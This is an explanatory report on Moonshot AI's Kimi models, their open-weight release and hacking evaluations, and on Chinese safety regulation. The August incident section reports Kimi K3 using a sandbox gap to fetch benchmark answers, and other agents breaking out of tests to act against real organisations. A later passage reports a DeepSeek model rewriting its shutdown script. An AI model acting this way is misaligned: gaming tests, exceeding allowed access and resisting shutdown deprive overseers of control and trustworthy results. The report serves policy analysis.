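# Should Chinese AI companies be part of international safety coordination? The case of Moonshot AI and Kimi

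## Who is Moonshot AI, and what would it mean to include it?

Moonshot AI is a private company in Beijing that develops Kimi, a family of large language models. These AI systems learn from vast amounts of text and can write, program and operate software. Kimi models are among the most capable that anyone can download, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on private servers.

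Moonshot's rise has intensified the dispute over whether Chinese developers should be part of international safety coordination. Such coordination means any arrangement in which developers or governments in different countries act together to reduce the risks of advanced AI, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI systems. People on both sides often have different arrangements in mind, from a seat at a hearing to a treaty limit on how capable a developer's models may become.

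### The company

According to The Next Web (2026), Yang Zhilin and friends from Tsinghua University founded Moonshot in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Yang had trained as a researcher in the United States, and Caixin Global (2026) lists a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, internships at Google Brain and Meta, and papers with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners. The company is named after Pink Floyd's album *The Dark Side of the Moon*. Yang had drummed in a student rock band whose guitarist, Zhou Xinyu, became a co-founder.

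Moonshot's first product was the chatbot Kimi Chat, released in October 2023. Its selling point was that it could take in long documents, up to 200,000 Chinese characters at once and, a few months later, 2 million. By November 2024 the company claimed 36 million monthly users. After the rival Chinese developer DeepSeek's advances in early 2025, investors cared less about user numbers and more about who had the best model. Moonshot cut its advertising, abandoned a model called K1 and put its resources into K2.

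Moonshot earns money from subscriptions and from selling other firms access to its models. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the company's annual recurring revenue at $300 million in June 2026. Its backers include Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan, three of China's largest technology companies. It also has American customers. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its own coding agent and that the delivery firm DoorDash gives Kimi its "lower-level work". Investors valued Moonshot at a little over $20 billion in May 2026. *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the valuation had reached around $50 billion by October and that a Hong Kong share listing was expected in early 2027.

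### From K2 to K3.1 Pro

Kimi K2 came out in July 2025 with one trillion parameters, the numbers set during training. No earlier open-weight model was larger. K2 Thinking followed in November 2025 and could work through a task by repeatedly reasoning, calling a tool such as a search engine, reading the result and planning again. *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put the limit at 300 tool calls. After interim versions including K2.5 and K2.6, Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot promised to publish them by 27 July and did so. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recorded a download size of 1.56 terabytes.

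K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, is K3 with much more post-training, the stage that trains a finished base model on graded tasks. The weights were online by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), and Huawei announced that its AI chips could run the model.

Whether this makes Moonshot a frontier developer, one whose models are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, depends on the task. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Those scores put it at the frontier on that test, but The Decoder (2026) placed K3 far behind the leading Western models in mathematics and hacking.

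### What a download gives away

A model's weights are its trained parameters. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model privately and alter it. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, the Stanford computer scientist James Landay stresses that open weights are not the same as open source. A developer can publish the weights without disclosing its data or training history. Moonshot, for instance, did not disclose the training data or specific training methods of K2 Thinking.

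Once Moonshot releases a model's files, it cannot recall or disable the copies on other people's machines. It also loses control of the safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. The filters run on the developer's servers, so a download does not include them. The refusal training is built into the weights, but anyone who has the weights can train them further until the model stops refusing. A company that hosts its model can close an abuser's account or patch a weakness overnight. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) points out that a developer whose files have spread widely has much less power to restrict access, watch for misuse or update safeguards. The K2 licence did not limit what people could use the model for, either. By Willison's account, Moonshot took the permissive MIT licence and added one requirement, that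 very large commercial products display the name "Kimi K2".

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* is a 1.56-terabyte file, too large to run on a laptop, and Dell lists a server with Nvidia's B300 chips as the compatible machine. Those hardware requirements keep out casual hobbyists but hardly hinder a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group.

Precautions for an open-weight model must therefore be built in before release. Moonshot tried one with K3.1 Pro by removing cyber-related material from the training data and practice tasks. This lowered the model's hacking score on the company's own test, but not below K3's. Data filtering has an advantage over refusal training because removing a model's refusals can't restore a skill it never learned, though someone with the weights and the right data could still teach it that skill.

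Publishing its model weights helps Moonshot cope with a shortage of computing power. Within days of K3's launch, the company had to stop taking new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing the weights brings in the computing capacity of every outside company that hosts the model, while Moonshot continues to sell its own access. Part of the shortage comes from US export controls, which since 2022 have restricted the sale of advanced chips and related technology to China. Any proposal for coordination has to account for the fact that asking Moonshot to withhold its weights for safety also means asking it to give up its way around the chip shortage.

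The dispute also involves distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. American and Chinese developers both do something like this. Gordon reported that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. The disagreement is over permission, and Anthropic has accused Moonshot of illicitly distilling its models.

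### Five things "inclusion" can mean

Consultation is the least demanding form of inclusion, because a company gives its view without promising anything. Moonshot came close to being consulted in a prominent setting on 23 September 2026, when the UN Security Council met to discuss AI and international security. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, cited Reuters in reporting that both companies would brief the Council. But 尚 and 谭 (2026), covering the meeting for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, named four invited speakers: Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The list included nobody from a Chinese company, and Xinhua didn't explain why Moonshot and DeepSeek were missing. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke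 for China.

A public commitment is more demanding, because outsiders can hold the company to its words. Moonshot made one by itself in October, when it declared that it aims not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability. Under that wording, Moonshot can publish a stronger Kimi as long as some closed American model is better at hacking. If Moonshot signed a common text with other developers, it would at least no longer write the promise and judge its compliance alone, though breaking that promise would carry no penalty either.

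Developers can also exchange safety methods. Moonshot, for example, could contribute its data filtering, since every developer of open-weight models has to work out how to remove dangerous skills without harming ordinary programming ability. But such knowledge is rarely useful only for safety, and a good list of what to filter out, for instance, is also a guide to what makes a model good at hacking.

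The two government bodies that matter most for testing are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body within the standards agency NIST. They do not need Moonshot's consent to examine a model that is on sale. They published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability on 23 July, a week after the launch and four days before the deadline for the weights, and found K3 well behind the leading American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The institutes mention no help from Moonshot, and the way K3 was hosted limited them to a selection of tests. They tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, which would normally require the developer's cooperation.

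Submitting a model for pre-release testing would go further than this. Moonshot would have to give testers the model before the public could use it, early enough to fix or withhold whatever alarmed the testers. It would also have to submit models often. K3.1 Pro came out three months after K3 and was built on the same base, but a July test of K3 could not have shown what the extra training added.

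Binding limits, the most demanding form, are rules, backed by penalties, on what a company may train or release. One might forbid publishing the weights of any model above a certain level of hacking ability. Another might be a pacing agreement, in which developers or states limit how fast AI capability grows. Moonshot cannot create such a rule on its own, because somebody else has to be able to enforce it.

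Support for one form of inclusion does not imply support for another. The US government, for example, supported testing Kimi but opposed binding limits on anyone. CAISI was testing Kimi K3 within a week of its launch. Two months later, at the Security Council, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that fast progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, and The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) described the US position as a rejection of international controls.

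Other combinations are possible. An American official who believes that Moonshot stole from Anthropic could refuse to share any methods with it and still want a government laboratory to test every new Kimi model before release. A Moonshot investor waiting for the Hong Kong listing might welcome the company briefing the UN and accepting a common text, but want it to oppose any limit that would delay the release of its next model weights. A researcher who fears losing control of AI may consider hearings a waste of time and care only about binding limits that apply to both Moonshot and OpenAI.

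### The company and the Chinese state

Including Moonshot is also different from including the Chinese government. Moonshot can change its training data, postpone a release or lend a model to testers, but it cannot bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. Beijing can bind every developer in China, and only Beijing can sign a treaty, but signing one would not show engineers abroad how Kimi behaves. A company could consult with others, make public commitments and exchange methods largely by itself if its government did not object, but binding limits between countries require the state.

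Moonshot is a private company, though it has some state investment. Corporate filings show Yang as the largest shareholder of its Chinese entity, with about 51.8%, and much of its money came from private technology companies. Song's *Moonshot AI raises $2 billion at valuation above $20 billion* reports that China Mobile, the state-owned telephone operator, and CPE, formerly CITIC Private Equity, joined the May 2026 funding round. Regulators have also influenced the company's structure. Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* links Moonshot's decision to unwind its overseas holding company to a new step by Chinese regulators. Sacra, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes investors' stakes moving from the Cayman Islands to the main Chinese operating company.

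Who controls the models matters more than who owns shares in the company. China's leaders say that AI must stay under human control, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) interprets this as control, in effect, by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Government agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the weights of their models. Moonshot was not named, but a general rule would probably apply to it too. In October Beijing also proposed restricting exports of AI technology that generates malware or finds software vulnerabilities. Depending on the final text, Moonshot might need official permission to give a foreign institute a model that is good at hacking.

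Moonshot's interests are still not identical to the state's. They overlapped in July, when Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source the day after K3's launch, as The Wire China (2026) reported. They would conflict if Beijing stopped the company from releasing its weights, because Moonshot relies on other people's computers to spread its models. The American government also constrains its companies. In 2026 it temporarily put export controls on two Anthropic models and told OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Dependence on a state is therefore not unique to Chinese firms and need not rule out an agreement with one, but Moonshot could keep its promises only as long as Beijing allowed it to.

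### The dispute

Supporters of inclusion can argue that precautions have to come before release, when only Moonshot and its government can take them, because anyone can download Kimi and nobody can restore safeguards to the copies. An agreement without Chinese developers would leave out some of the models that are hardest to control. It would also give every American developer an excuse not to slow down.

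Opponents can answer that the Chinese government, the main rival of the United States, can overrule any promise Moonshot makes. If outsiders cannot detect cheating, limits will restrain only those who comply, while shared methods help a competitor catch up. The institutes can also test Kimi without offering Moonshot anything in return, as they did with K3.

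## How dangerous is Kimi, according to outside testers?

Outside testers have mostly tested Kimi's hacking ability. The main public evidence is the July 2026 assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, which placed K3 behind the strongest American models but ahead of the previous best open-weight model. They also found that K3 could take over a small, badly defended network if someone told it to and gave it a way in. They did not report on risks from biological weapons or loss of human control.

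### Building an exploit

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in building exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model receives a version of V8 that contains the flaw, along with the patch that repairs it. The model therefore doesn't have to find the flaw, only build the most powerful exploit it can. The scoring software checks for 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The score is the share of milestones reached across all 41 flaws.

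K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai that had been the strongest open-weight model for hacking in June. But all of K3's points came from lesser milestones. It didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, whereas the strongest models did so on 20 on average. Arbitrary code execution lets an attacker break into someone's computer by running their own program on it, which is much more serious than crashing a browser.

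The headline scores alone make K3 look closer to the American models. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. K3 scored a few points below Opus 4.8 and far below Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 got 21.4% in that earlier round, so a difference of two or three points between the two reports means little.

### Attacking a simulated network

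The institutes also tested K3 on a cyber range, a practice network where a model can carry out a whole attack without harming anyone. This range, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, ending with the theft of data. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

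On average K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Step 17 is slightly less than halfway through the work, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as the trade publication TechInformed noted. Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in April, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.6, from February, averaged 16, which puts K3 about five months behind Anthropic on this test.

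K3 finished the range in one of ten attempts. This shows that K3 can do it, but not how reliably, since the result fits a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access to the network.

The range was easier to attack than a real company's network in several ways. Its builders had included a route for the attacker to find, it had no defenders or defensive software, and models weren't penalised for actions that would set off alarms. A competent security team might have stopped K3 long before step 17. However, many small organisations have nobody watching for alarms, and an attacker there could restart the model after it failed. Repeated attempts are also cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated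 that a full-length run cost $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for Opus 4.6. It gave no figure for K3.

### Ability and access

The American models ran without their system-level safeguards, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. K3 ran with Moonshot's safeguards, which did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations.

This is a sensible way to rank ability but a poor guide to which model would help a criminal more. A criminal running K3 privately gets roughly the ability the institutes measured, whereas the public versions of the American models have their safeguards on. The gap in usefulness to a criminal is therefore probably smaller than the gap in scores.

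CAISI tested refusals separately for GLM-5.2. The model refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten exploit-building tasks whose wording wasn't openly malicious. The institutes published no such breakdown for K3. Even a good result would have been only limited reassurance, because anyone can retrain the model.

K3's overall rating is also less certain than the other models' ratings because it comes from ExploitBench alone, while theirs draw on many tasks of several kinds. K3's hosting arrangement limited what the institutes could run. CAISI combines benchmarks into a single scale of hacking ability that works like a chess rating. A 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so an even chance becomes about 91%.

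The scores may also understate what K3 could do for a skilled user. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that a cheaper open model can equal a frontier one if it has a better harness, the software around a model that directs its work. The Czech company Aisle reproduced Mythos's results this way. But Aisle's work was about finding flaws, while ExploitBench gives the model a flaw at the start, and K3 fell short at using it to take control of the machine. AISI acknowledges that its own set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

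### A second tester

The security firm Irregular, which also tests models for American developers, hosted K3 itself and ran it on three sets of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on short technical problems. K3 was the first open-weight model the firm had seen solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry an attack through many stages and recover from setbacks. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had solved any of its challenges. On FrontierCyber, where models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware, K3 made progress but did not solve any of the challenges.

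Like the institutes, Irregular found that K3 knows a good deal about hacking and can keep an attack going for longer than earlier open models, but often fails to turn partial progress into a finished break-in. Irregular attributes these failures more to unreliability over long operations than to a lack of knowledge. That is not very reassuring, because developers are working hard to make their models more reliable at long tasks of every kind, including ordinary programming.

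### How fast Kimi has gained

Kimi was much less of a concern a year ago. CAISI evaluated K2 Thinking in November 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It trailed American models on CVE-Bench and Cybench, both hacking tests. On CVE-Bench, K2 Thinking solved 50.5% of tasks, against 65.6% for GPT-5. On Cybench, it solved 40%, against 73.5% for GPT-5 and 49.5% for gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI was already offering for free.

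CAISI found that K2 Thinking's answers in Chinese matched about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in the test, compared with 7% in English. This matters to anyone choosing a chatbot, but it doesn't indicate whether Kimi can break into a network. CAISI also found that, a month after release, K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point.

CAISI used different hacking tests for K2 Thinking and K3, so their scores can't be compared directly. UK AISI has measured the trend among open-weight models more directly. In July, it found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI said it would run the same comparison on K3 once its weights were out, but its list of posts, which runs into the autumn, includes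 no such result.

### The newest American models

Leading American models have become much better at cyberattacks since July. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers a new cyber range called Zero Energy. Its designers tried to build a secure company network and planted no way in, so a model had to find its own. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

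Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The conditions again favoured the attacker, because UK AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models a head start. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

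UK AISI did not include Kimi in that report, but Irregular's tests allow a rough comparison. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% of the FrontierCyber challenges at each of the easy, medium and hard levels. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard. K3 had solved none of the challenges at these levels. If GPT-5.6 Sol could not get through Zero Energy, K3 almost certainly couldn't either.

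K3's published results come nowhere near OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber ability. OpenAI gives a model that rating if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. The one range K3 completed was small and vulnerable by design. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical ability for Astra.

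How long the gap will last is much less clear. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, a model anyone can download would match GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027. UK AISI warned against this kind of projection because it took its measurements before open models had to match the large jumps of spring 2026. Those jumps may be harder to copy. But K3 finished The Last Ones once in July, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

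### The August incident

On 7 August 2026, news broke that K3 had escaped from a test environment. Early coverage suggested that the British government had run the test. *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, described "a sandbox from the British government's AI Security Institute" (a sandbox is a sealed-off environment for running software safely). A later version of the story, in Insurance Journal (2026), in effect corrected this, reporting that Frontier Security, an American start-up, had run the test on its own, using the institute's free software. The institute said it had not been involved.

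The British government supplied the testing tool, Inspect, but did not run the test. Inspect is open-source software for evaluating AI models, and its users decide what a model can reach. Frontier said it had not meant to allow internet access. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that UK AISI told WIRED the company's claims were "inaccurate and irresponsible" and that users are responsible for configuring the software.

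K3's behavior in Frontier's defensive security exercise was closer to cheating on a test than to escaping from a restricted system. The settings blocked most of the internet but left the code-sharing site GitHub open. K3 found this gap, downloaded the public files for the exercise and read the answers, but it attacked nobody. Paganini (2026) reports in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* that Frontier itself made clear the model had not had unrestricted access.

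Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, went further, concluding that K3 lacks the guardrails of other models and is "a very good hacking model". The incident isn't evidence of K3's hacking ability, because K3 skipped the exercise. Showing that it lacks other models' guardrails would require testing American models in the same leaky sandbox, and other evidence suggests that they would have cheated too. According to its own summary, UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* reported that OpenAI employees said much the same about frontier models in general at the Black Hat security conference.

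American models had done worse in the preceding weeks. Scientific American reported that an agent running on OpenAI models left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to score highly on a security benchmark. Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked outside organisations during tests. In a statement quoted by Willison, Meta told reporters that its model Muse Spark had got into another company's systems after a configuration error by Irregular. UK AISI had its own incident on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents in a routine evaluation took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of their filters. AISI's later investigation concerned Anthropic's Mythos 5.

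The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) gives Frontier's fair reply that the American models were unreleased, or testers had lowered their safeguards, whereas anybody could download the K3 that Frontier tested. A company that finds such behaviour in an unreleased model can delay it, as OpenAI did with Astra the same week. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) quotes security specialists who were surprised that the laboratories had lacked the controls to notice the escapes in real time. That criticism applies to American companies at least as much as to Moonshot. The summer's incidents are a reason for safety coordination to include sharing what testers learn about containment, since several companies had made the same mistake within weeks.

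### What Moonshot changed in K3.1 Pro

To show the effect of filtering K3.1 Pro's training data, Moonshot compared the model with a similar version trained on unfiltered data. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws in a controlled environment, the filtered model scored 81.0% and the unfiltered one 90.5%, AsiaOne reported. The filtered model failed twice as often, on 19% of the test instead of 9.5%, but still solved most of it.

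Those numbers are hard to interpret from outside the company. A test on which a model scores 90.5% is nearly saturated, and it may not include the hard problems that K3 failed in the institutes' tests. The filtering could have removed much of the model's ability to solve such problems, or hardly any. Testing K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench would help, particularly if it showed whether the model can achieve arbitrary code execution, which K3 never did.

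No independent test of K3.1 Pro seems to have been published. AsiaOne noted in October that nobody had independently verified Moonshot's results, and AISI's list of posts includes no test of the model. The only available measurements appear to be Moonshot's own. The model's weights have been public since early November, so an outsider could check them without asking anyone's permission.

In October, UK AISI assessed data filtering, the method Moonshot uses, as a safeguard for open-weight protein models. AISI found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable once somebody trains the model further. Protein models are very different from Kimi, and hacking knowledge may be harder to separate from ordinary programming than dangerous biology is from the rest of biology. The result still supports taking Moonshot's approach seriously, though not relying on it alone.

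### Danger below the frontier

Moonshot's promise not to extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability also restricts the company less now, because the Zero Energy results put that frontier much further ahead of K3 than it was in July.

Criminals can download K3, and testing has shown that it could sometimes break into the network of a badly defended clinic or town council, at least once someone has obtained initial access. GPT-6.2 Astra is more dangerous than Kimi, but that doesn't make these networks any safer. A safety agreement that covered only the world's most capable models could leave this risk untouched. One that set a fixed limit on the hacking ability of downloadable models would address it, but only if Moonshot and its Chinese competitors took part. K3 and GLM-5.2, the two strongest open-weight models for hacking that the institutes compared in July, both came from Beijing.

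The test results do not settle how strict such a limit should be. Open-weight models also help defenders, who can run them privately on sensitive systems, and Moonshot argues that they let more organisations check old software that gets little attention. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) opposes a British ban on Chinese open-weight models because it would fall hardest on firms that can't afford the big American laboratories' fees. The institutes measured what K3 can do on a practice network, and they have not shown that it has made real attacks more common.

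Defenders can do a good deal without any agreement. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which people with access to the strongest closed systems can find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. This works best for organisations with money and security staff. The networks that K3 could already attack belong to organisations that lack these resources and can do little with a few months' warning. Precautions that Moonshot takes before it publishes the weights help them more.

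## What do Chinese developers do about safety, and what does Beijing require?

Chinese law already requires Moonshot to test Kimi before offering it to the public in China. Most of those tests concern what the model says, especially about politics, and hardly any cover the hacking ability that UK AISI and CAISI measured. So far, Chinese companies have mostly decided for themselves whether to check their models for dangerous abilities and whether to publish the results.

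### Before a model goes public

The main binding rules are China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) oversees them. A standard that took effect in November 2025 sets out what a company must do under it, according to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics.

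The company must first filter and label its training data by set methods to control what the model will later produce. Next, it compiles a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering every language and type of content the service offers, which it must update at least monthly. Testers put the questions to the model and check that its answers count as safe under the standard. The company then files the model with the CAC and can launch legally only if the model meets the regulator's standards.

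The standard lists 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values" come first, including undermining national unity and promoting extremism. A body that helped draft the standard also helped write sample questions, some of which test whether a model identifies advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, or Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". The rest of the list covers discrimination, trade secrets, privacy and wrong answers in fields such as medicine, which would be more familiar to a European regulator.

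The standard covers 31 risks, but it doesn't require a company to measure how well its model can hack or how much it could help someone make a pathogen. A February 2024 version advised developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make malware and biological weapons, but it set no tests for these behaviors. Under this standard, K3's score on ExploitBench would not have affected whether Moonshot could launch K3 in China.

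The rules also don't cover models that a company uses only internally, even though a loss of control could begin with one of them. They don't cover changes that people abroad make to a model after downloading it, either.

In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says that Beijing turned its attention this year from what AI says to what it does. This has mostly produced guidance rather than law. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has not rushed to add binding rules since those on generative AI, and exerts its influence through yearly updates to a framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that a recent revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI but gave developers no new duties. Officials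 have since announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI.

### The December 2024 pledge

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) covers some of what the law leaves out. Seventeen companies initially signed it, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai) and a ByteDance subsidiary. Moonshot was not among them, though it may have joined later.

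The signatories promised to put a named leader and a specialist team in charge of safety. They also promised to have experts attack the companies' models to find weaknesses before each release or update, to protect their data and infrastructure, and to tell the public about their models' abilities, limits and risks. Their research was to include "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents. For open-source projects, they promised "appropriate safety measures". The text does not define "appropriate" and contains no deadlines or penalties.

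*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found strong similarities between the Chinese pledge and the commitments that mostly Western developers made in Seoul in May 2024. The main difference is that the Seoul commitments include setting red lines, levels of danger that companies will not cross, and the Chinese pledge does not. Singer suggests that Beijing may have found red lines too restrictive while it was trying to assure companies that it would not overregulate them. But the alliance behind the pledge works under the guidance of China's industry ministry, and some of the alliance's earlier recommendations became the basis for regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so the pledge could be an early draft of binding rules.

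In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, launched an expanded version with other institutions. Secrss reports that the new version added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks, and that CAICT planned to promote compliance through disclosure and testing.

Signing has been a poor predictor of how companies behave. DeepSeek signed in 2024 but received a failing grade in a 2026 comparison of companies' safety practices. Moonshot, which was not among the first signatories, removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data.

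### What companies publish

Only five of China's ten leading developers published any safety test results with even one release over the past year. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) takes that count from Concordia AI, a Chinese research organisation that follows AI safety in the country and tests models itself.

Thorbecke doesn't name the five, so the count doesn't show whether Moonshot is one of them. Concordia AI published its annual report on 14 July, according to *AI Safety in China*, its newsletter index. If the count comes from that report, it predates K3 by two days. Moonshot would probably meet the same standard today, because it published hacking scores for K3.1 Pro in October. Those scores cover one kind of danger, on a test that Moonshot designed.

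Nobody seems to have published the same count for American developers. The nearest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which reviewers graded leading companies on their safety practices. Anthropic came first overall, and OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran more kinds of tests and worked with more outside testers. The best American developers are well ahead, but the American company xAI was one of three that failed, along with DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

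Safety reporting is patchy everywhere. Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag*, summarising Stanford's AI Index, reports that most frontier laboratories publish capability scores but no comparable scores for safety, fairness or security. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks Stanford tracked.

Chinese companies have published more about safety since the autumn. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases, apparently all Chinese, from 2021 to mid-September 2026. About 31 of them (3.6%) came with a safety report. Tencent then issued an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, becoming the first major Chinese AI company to include outside evaluations of frontier risks. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and published its weights in stages. Alibaba added safeguards to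 its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Concordia AI also tested a DeepSeek model in late November and found that it tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) puts the rate of these attempts at 12% with the provider's filters on and 40% without them. The higher rate is the relevant one for anyone who downloads the weights.

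### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published the most detailed Chinese policy so far on when to release a model's weights. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will approve online access and downloadable weights separately. If it plans to publish a model's weights, it will test the model without the filters that run on its servers, then compare it with rival models in each area of risk.

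| How dangerous the model is in a given area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Less than the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| At least as much as the strongest open-weight model, but less than the leading closed models | An analysis against red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| At least as much as the leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

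DeepSeek's policy is stricter than Moonshot's promise not to extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability. K3 would have fallen in the middle row of the table when it came out, so the policy would have required extra checks and the committee's approval. Moonshot's promise would have required nothing for that release.

The policy has weaknesses too. The committee has at least seven members, and 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that they come from DeepSeek's own departments, with outside experts invited when necessary. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full analysis of safety margins. However, future releases will include a statement of the risks DeepSeek assessed and its reasons for publishing.

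A limit set by comparison with rivals also loosens as those rivals advance. If another company publishes a very capable hacking model, DeepSeek can release anything slightly weaker under its standard procedure. Moonshot's promise has the same flaw. A fixed limit would avoid this, but a company that adopted one alone would have to hold back models while its competitors published theirs.

### Is a shortage of chips to blame?

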